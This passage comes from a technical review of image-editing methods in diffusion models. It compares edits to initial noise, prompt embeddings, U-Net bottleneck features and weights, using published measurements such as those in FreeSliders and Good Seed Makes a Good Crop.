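A concept slider moves this kind of arithmetic into the weights, since it is trained to match a similar sum of noise predictions. Training turns the sum into products (a · h) b, which the network recomputes for every noisy image. The weights in effect store a rule for computing the shift, which would explain why a slider works with new seeds although a stored noise vector does not. Golenderov and colleagues do the reverse when they extract a direction in the model's predictions from their lamp LoRA.

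Guidance can also produce predictions that no change of prompt can. Suppose the toy model's neutral prompt has β = 0 and its "white" prompt has β = 0.83. At the first step, with a guidance scale of 7.5, the combined prediction for the pixel is 7.5 × 0.68 = 5.1, far beyond white. No value of β gives this prediction, because the tanh never exceeds 1. For the same reason, a slider inside the tanh could not be trained to match such a target.

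### Pulling bottleneck directions back to the noisy image

*Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) converts a word into a bottleneck vector. To find a vector for "female", the method generates images with the prompt "a photo of a female face", then uses the model to reconstruct them with the prompt "a photo of a face". It adds the same vector to the bottleneck at every step and optimises it to minimise the reconstruction error. Since the second prompt omits "female", the vector has to supply that concept.

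A bottleneck direction can in turn become a change to the noisy image. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, treat the first half of the U-Net as a function from x_t to the bottleneck h_t. Its Jacobian J = ∂h_t/∂x_t predicts that a small change v in the noisy image changes the bottleneck by u = Jv. They measure the size of v by its effect on the bottleneck:

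‖v‖²_pb = vᵀJᵀJv

This is called a pullback because it carries the bottleneck's measure of distance back to the noisy image. Singular value decomposition then pairs the directions in the two places,

J v_i = λ_i u_i

so that moving the noisy image along v_i moves the bottleneck along u_i, with λ_i as the exchange rate. Suppose two such directions have λ = 2 and λ = 0.1. A bottleneck shift of length 1 along the first requires a change of 0.5 in the noisy image. Along the second it requires a change of 10, which is probably too large for the linear approximation to hold.

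To edit a photograph, Park and colleagues invert it with DDIM, denoise it to a chosen step, move the noisy image x_t once along one of the strongest directions, v_i, and continue sampling. Adding v_i directly sometimes produced noisy images, so they add γ · [ε_θ(x_t + v_i) − ε_θ(x_t)] instead, where γ sets the strength of the edit. In their examples, edits at the first step changed age or species, and edits after 40 per cent of the steps changed details such as facial expression. When they computed the directions for Stable Diffusion with the prompt "lion", all the strongest ones led towards lions, so the prompt affects which changes to the noisy image are meaningful.

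Each direction is specific to one image. To reuse it on a second image, the method converts it to a bottleneck direction, projects that onto the second image's strongest bottleneck directions, and converts the result back. This worked at the first step, where different images have similar directions, but gave poor results after 40 per cent of the steps. Zhang and colleagues report that averaging directions from an earlier pullback method did not give a global direction for many attributes. In Stable Diffusion, some of Park and colleagues' directions caused abrupt changes in the image.

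Changing the noisy image cannot reproduce every bottleneck shift. Stable Diffusion's bottleneck has five times as many dimensions as its latent, so small changes to the latent can span at most a fifth of the bottleneck's dimensions. The face models have more pixel values than bottleneck values, so this limit does not apply to them. Even in those models, editing x_t differs from editing the bottleneck because it also changes the features in the skip connections.

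The same idea can apply to the whole sampling process. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats deterministic sampling as one function from the seed to the finished image, and measures distances in the noise by how much the image changes. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that this takes a lot of computation because it needs the Jacobian of a long chain of functions, one for each of perhaps 100 steps.

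In the toy model, the seed determines the finished pixel even where the exact Jacobian is zero. Every seed below 0 gives −1 and every seed above 0 gives +1, so at a seed of −0.5 the derivative of the pixel with respect to the seed is zero. A search that follows the derivative would leave the seed where it is, although raising it by slightly more than 0.5 would turn the pixel white.

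## Measured comparisons of the four places

Edits in different places can have identical effects in the toy model, but real edits only approximate one another, and some work better than others. A fair comparison uses the same model, attributes, seeds and measures for every edit. Few researchers have made one, and none of the studies below covers all four places.

### Five sliders on the same model

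*FreeSliders* compares concept sliders, prompt sliders and Prompt-to-Prompt with two further methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

- An embedding edit adds μ · (e₊ − e₋) to the embedding of a neutral prompt, where e₊ and e₋ are the embeddings of two contrasting prompts and μ is the strength.
- The training-free method adds μ · (ε_θ(x_t, c₊) − ε_θ(x_t, c₋)) to the noise prediction at each step.

The researchers tested ten attributes, including smiling, glasses, beards, car damage and room clutter. They used 100 seeds for each attribute and seven strengths for each seed.

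They first criticise the usual measure, the change in CLIP score. Let a(x, c) be the CLIP score of image x for description c, and x_μ the image at strength μ. The measure averages

|a(x_μ, c₊) − a(x_0, c₊)|

over all strengths except zero. A slider that changes the face abruptly at the lowest setting and then does nothing more can therefore score higher than one that changes it gradually. The measure also ignores the opposite description, c₋. Because of the absolute value, even a "smiling" slider that makes faces frown can score well.

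They replace it with three measures. Range compares the two ends of the slider, x_max and x_min:

range = ½ · [a(x_max, c₊) − a(x_min, c₊) + a(x_min, c₋) − a(x_max, c₋)]

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the changes in CLIP score between neighbouring settings. Preservation is the average LPIPS distance from the neutral image. The overall score is range / (1 + LPIPS) + 1 − unevenness.

| Edit | What it changes | Range | Unevenness | LPIPS | Overall score |
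|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept slider | U-Net weights | 2.54 | 0.276 | 0.062 | 3.11 |
| Prompt slider | one word's vector | 0.08 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.78 |
| Embedding edit | prompt embedding | 0.93 | 0.285 | 0.019 | 1.62 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | attention maps | 0.57 | 0.257 | 0.125 | 1.24 |
| Training-free method | noise predictions | 2.85 | 0.283 | 0.018 | 3.56 |

The overall score depends mostly on range. If the concept slider's LPIPS fell from 0.062 to 0.018, its overall score would rise by only about 0.10. Unevenness differs little between the methods. Prompt-to-Prompt left the lipstick images practically unchanged, so its unevenness there should be 0 by the published definition, but the reported value is 0.30.

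The concept slider's LoRA learns to imitate what the training-free method computes directly, so the difference between their results mainly shows how much the LoRA loses in copying its target. It is weak evidence about whether weights are a good place to edit. The difference is also small, since the ranges differ by 0.31 and the published spread around each is about 0.8.

The prompt slider's failure looks more like a fault in this implementation than a limit of prompt editing. At the standard strengths of −3 to 3, its range for smiling was −4.70, so the "smiling" end fitted the description of a frown better. In Sridhar and Vasconcelos' own tests, prompt sliders raised CLIP scores.

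### The choice of strength changes the ranking

A strength of 3 is not comparable across these methods, so the researchers also choose strengths automatically. Their procedure tries values up to 16 and keeps the largest at which the ratio of CLIP score to LPIPS stays above a threshold. It then spaces the settings so that the CLIP score rises evenly. The main results use whichever strengths, standard or automatic, performed better for each method.

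Automatic strengths raised the concept slider's average range from 1.60 to 2.54. For lipstick, however, they reduced the slider's range from 1.22 to 0.11 and the embedding edit's range from 2.28 to 0.40. The weights and the prompt embedding both offer considerable control over lipstick at the standard strengths, which a reader who saw only the automatic results would miss.

The procedure is also slower than training a concept slider. It generates 390 images per attribute and takes 31 minutes, while training a slider takes 22 minutes. Sampling takes 9.5 seconds with the training-free method and 6.5 seconds with a trained slider.

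The ranking of the methods also changed when the researchers moved from images to video and sound. They used CogVideoX-2B for video and Stable Audio Open for sound, with ten attributes each and ten seeds per attribute. They scored the sounds with CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP. LPAPS is the audio counterpart of LPIPS. The table's video columns describe appearance rather than motion.

| Edit | Video: range | Video: LPIPS | Audio: range | Audio: LPAPS |
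|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept slider | 1.17 | 0.08 | 5.78 | 2.72 |
| Embedding edit | 1.30 | 0.04 | 6.13 | 4.21 |
| Training-free method | 1.52 | 0.03 | 6.04 | 2.13 |
| Prompt slider | −0.17 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | – | – | 6.75 | 4.19 |

(The main results give the concept slider's video LPIPS as 0.761, but the detailed results give 0.08, which fits its overall score better.)

The embedding edit's average range was just over a third of the concept slider's in images, but slightly larger than the slider's in video and audio. The results also differed greatly between attributes. With automatic strengths, the concept slider had a range of 4.98 for the waves around a sailboat, compared with 0.68 for the embedding edit. For a person's walking speed, the slider's range was 0.18 and the embedding edit's was 2.46. These results give no reason to prefer either weights or prompts in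 general.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

The results of the two published tests of concept sliders for age in SDXL differ by a factor of two, so a similar difference between two methods tested in separate papers is weak evidence that one method is better.

A score also depends on the prompts used to compute it. In *FreeSliders*, the positive prompt for age describes a very old, wrinkly person, but the negative prompt describes "detailed facial features, clear skin" and does not mention youth. A slider that removes wrinkles without making the person look younger could therefore score well. The researchers also use the same prompts to make the edits and to score them. They say that the old measure often disagrees with human perception, but they support this with example sliders rather than human ratings.

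Measurements for other places are in different units. Studies of initial noise report how accurately a probe predicts the finished image (61 per cent for smiling), and the Asyrp study of the bottleneck reports participants' preferences (95 per cent). Neither figure can be compared directly with a CLIP range of 2.54.

### Fixing the seed or the prompt

Another kind of comparison fixes either the seed or the prompt and varies the other. The largest, *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), generated about 46 million images by using 1,024 seeds with each of 22,512 prompts in both Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, a distilled model that needs only one step.

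A classifier trained on 9,000 images per seed identified which seed had produced an unseen image with 99.99 per cent accuracy for Stable Diffusion and 99.96 per cent for SDXL Turbo. Guessing would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time. Every seed therefore leaves a recognisable trace across many prompts, but the trace need not have any meaning. The researchers could not interpret their maps of the image regions the classifier relied on. The classifier may use a faint pattern that no person would notice.

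To test composition, they combined 40 kinds of object with 21 adjectives, or with none, in prompts such as "a pale bowl" and "a round bowl". For a given kind of object, position, size and depth depended largely on the seed and changed little with the adjective. Some seeds also tended to produce greyscale pictures, borders or large areas of sky.

A seed seems to fix the layout only among similar prompts, such as those that differ by an adjective. When Yu and colleagues changed "dog" to "cat" and kept the seed, the composition changed completely. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise states that similar prompts with the same noise tend to share pose, colour gradients and composition, but not necessarily the details of what the picture shows.

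The prompt's influence also depends on the seed. Wang and colleagues note that some seeds give images that match the prompt even with weak guidance, while others give images that depart from it despite strong guidance. The share of the image determined by the seed or the prompt therefore varies.

Measurements inside the network can exaggerate the seed's role. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation* (2022) compared 20 sets of ten images. Each set used either one prompt with different seeds or one seed with different prompts. At every layer, the network's features varied significantly more between seeds than between prompts. But the test was meant to explain the first step, when the network receives pure noise and the seed is bound to dominate. Images from the same seed could still differ dramatically between prompts.

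The usual image measures have a similar bias. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, tried to recover the secret prompt behind an image. They found that LPIPS, CLIP similarity and the distance between latents all responded more strongly to a change of seed than to a change of style words. In their example, a search that did not know the seed returned "An alien" for a picture of a dog. An edit that rearranges the scene can therefore look large on these measures even if the attribute has barely changed. (The test varied style words and not the subject, so it does not show that seeds outweigh prompts in general.)

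*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* also switched to another seed partway through sampling and found no visible effect. The researchers concluded that the initial noise matters much more than the noise added later. But they used DDIM, which in its usual form adds no later noise, so changing the seed midway would make no difference. Repeating the experiment with a sampler that adds noise during sampling would test their conclusion.

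*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that the same seed can produce different images depending on how the software groups images into batches. The lowest average similarity for a diffusion model was 0.686 on SSIM, where identical images score 1. Researchers comparing edits should therefore generate the edited and unedited images with the same batch size and numerical precision. Otherwise, part of an edit's apparent side effect may come from the hardware.

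*Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* (2026) compares ordinary and modified starting noise on 100 prompts with five seeds per prompt, keeping everything else the same. It averages the five results for each prompt before comparing the two types of noise, so that five videos of the same scene do not count as independent evidence.

An edit to the initial noise can take its direction from the prompt and the weights. In *Determinism of Randomness*, Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compute how the prompt changes the network's prediction at the noisiest step. They adjust the initial noise using only the part of this change that is perpendicular to it, then restore the noise's original length.

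### Schaerf's four properties

Schaerf covers more places than any of these studies but takes no measurements. She scores the noise, the prompt embedding, the compressed image and the network's layers on density, smoothness, organisation and relevance. She bases these scores partly on pictures that show the effect of adding suitably distributed noise or the values for "A dog" at each place in her summary.

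She judges the initial noise to be dense but only partly smooth and partly relevant. A small change to it gives a similar picture, but a slightly larger one suddenly gives a completely different picture. The prompt embedding is fairly dense and smooth, and she finds it influential but poorly organised. Its end-of-text row is especially smooth, but she considers it irrelevant to the finished image. The compressed image is not dense, smooth or organised.

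These verdicts are useful as hypotheses, but the tests cannot support a ranking of the places. Schaerf does not match the size of the changes across places, so one may seem less smooth only because she disturbed it more. For the layers, she relies on a different test, the swapping experiment described earlier. To judge how organised the prompt embedding is, she cites only one path, from a dog to an astronomer on a horse, and a path between more similar subjects, such as two breeds of dog, might have given a better result.

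Her judgement that the compressed image has "purely arbitrary" relevance is also hard to accept. She defines a place as relevant if changing it changes the picture, and the decoder computes the whole picture from the compressed image, so by her definition it should be completely relevant. The compressed image does lack organisation, but that is separate from its relevance.

### When an edit acts

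Timing also differs between places. A new seed acts before the first step, Kwon and colleagues' bottleneck edits act during roughly the first half of sampling, and concept sliders usually start a little later and stay on until the end. Even *FreeSliders* does not start all the methods at the same point. Its LoRAs start at timestep 800, after about ten of the 50 sampling steps, while the training-free method and the embedding edit start after 15. The lower LPIPS of these two methods may come partly from their later start.

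Handke, Koulischer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured when a class becomes predictable. If c is the class and H its uncertainty in bits, the information that has arrived by step t is

T_t = H(c) − H(c | x_t)

A choice between two equally likely classes has 1 bit of total uncertainty. If the remaining uncertainty falls from 0.9 to 0.2 bits during an interval, that interval contributes 0.7 bits of information about the class.

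To estimate this, they trained one model on all of CIFAR-10 and separate models on airplanes, birds, cats, cars and deer. At each step, they compared how well the class model and the general model predicted the next noisy image:

log P(c | x_t) = log P(c | x_{t+1}) − (‖x_t − μ(x_{t+1}; c)‖² − ‖x_t − μ(x_{t+1})‖²) / (2σ_t²)

μ is the prediction before the sampler adds fresh noise. If the deer model's prediction is closer to the actual next image, the probability of "deer" rises. The study used 1,000 generated images for each side of a decision.

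Most of the information arrived at intermediate steps, and almost none at the end. The timing varied by class. For example, deer separated from cars earlier than from animals such as cats, presumably because deer and cars share less structure. The same effect appears in a one-dimensional example with possible outcomes at −8, −4, 6 and 8. A fairly noisy value can be enough to rule out the negative outcomes, but distinguishing 6 from 8 requires much less noise.

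Handke and colleagues used a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, so an early x_t leaves several outcomes open. Their results are therefore consistent with Chen and colleagues' proof that a DDIM seed contains all the information about the finished image's label. Handke and colleagues' experiments covered only images 32 pixels wide, generated without text prompts, and their "not deer" model is the general model, which was also trained on deer. They say the method still needs testing on more complex data such as ImageNet.

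Premkumar (2026), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, supports the general picture with a different calculation. The information between an image and its label can be written as a weighted sum, over all noise levels, of

‖s(x_t | y) − s(x_t)‖²

where y is the label and s is the gradient of the log probability, which the network estimates. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this same difference. Premkumar finds that it mainly affects the early part of generation and fades as the model fills in fine texture. Most of the information in the network serves that texture, which says little about the class. He places the effect somewhat earlier than Handke and colleagues do, but both find that the last steps contribute little to class identity.

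An edit that begins late will therefore tend to preserve the scene, whichever of the four places it changes, but it may fail on attributes that are already fixed. To separate the effect of place from that of timing, researchers could apply a prompt change, a bottleneck shift and a LoRA over the same few intervals, adjusting the strength of each until the attribute changes by the same amount. This test cannot include the initial noise directly, because the noise acts only once. The nearest substitute is a single change to the noisy image x_t at the start of each interval, as in Park and colleagues' method.

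### The four places side by side

A dagger (†) in the table means that none of these studies tests the point by comparing at least two of the four places on the same model, images and attributes.

| | Initial noise | Prompt embedding | Bottleneck | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What supplies the direction | Seed search, a score for the finished image, or labelled images | Contrasting prompts, example pictures or gradients | CLIP loss, principal components, contrasting prompts or labelled images | Contrasting prompts, picture pairs or labelled models |
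| Attributes it handles well | Position, size and depth of objects † | Attributes with a name, such as age or glasses | Smiles, age, glasses and pose in face models | Age, glasses and rust; eye size with picture pairs |
| Is one direction global? | Little evidence beyond one smile direction † | Often, for related nouns | Largely, for aligned faces † | Often, for many seeds and related prompts |
| What else tends to change | The whole picture, or its quality † | Layout and background, especially with early edits | Correlated attributes, such as age with glasses | Race or gender, unless training protects them |
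| Training cost | None, but a search or optimisation for each image † | None for subtraction; 5,000 steps for textual inversion † | About 20 minutes on three graphics cards for Asyrp † | 22 minutes for a concept slider in *FreeSliders* † |
| Claims with evidence | Determination without a prompt; modest readability; control, often with distortion | Readability of noun properties; control; partly a global direction and isolation | Readability; control; a global direction for faces; partial isolation | Control; a widely usable change; partial isolation |

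Cells without a dagger can still rest on narrow comparisons. *FreeSliders* and *Text Slider* compare the prompt with the weights, mainly in Stable Diffusion. The Asyrp user study compares the bottleneck with the weights, in face and church models. CLIP probes compare the prompt embedding with the bottleneck, but only for readability.

These results do not show that the bottleneck is a better place to edit than the prompt embedding. Participants preferred bottleneck edits to those made with DiffusionCLIP, which changes the weights. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, concept sliders, which also change the weights, had a larger range than embedding edits. The two comparisons cannot be combined, because DiffusionCLIP and concept sliders are different methods tested on different models.
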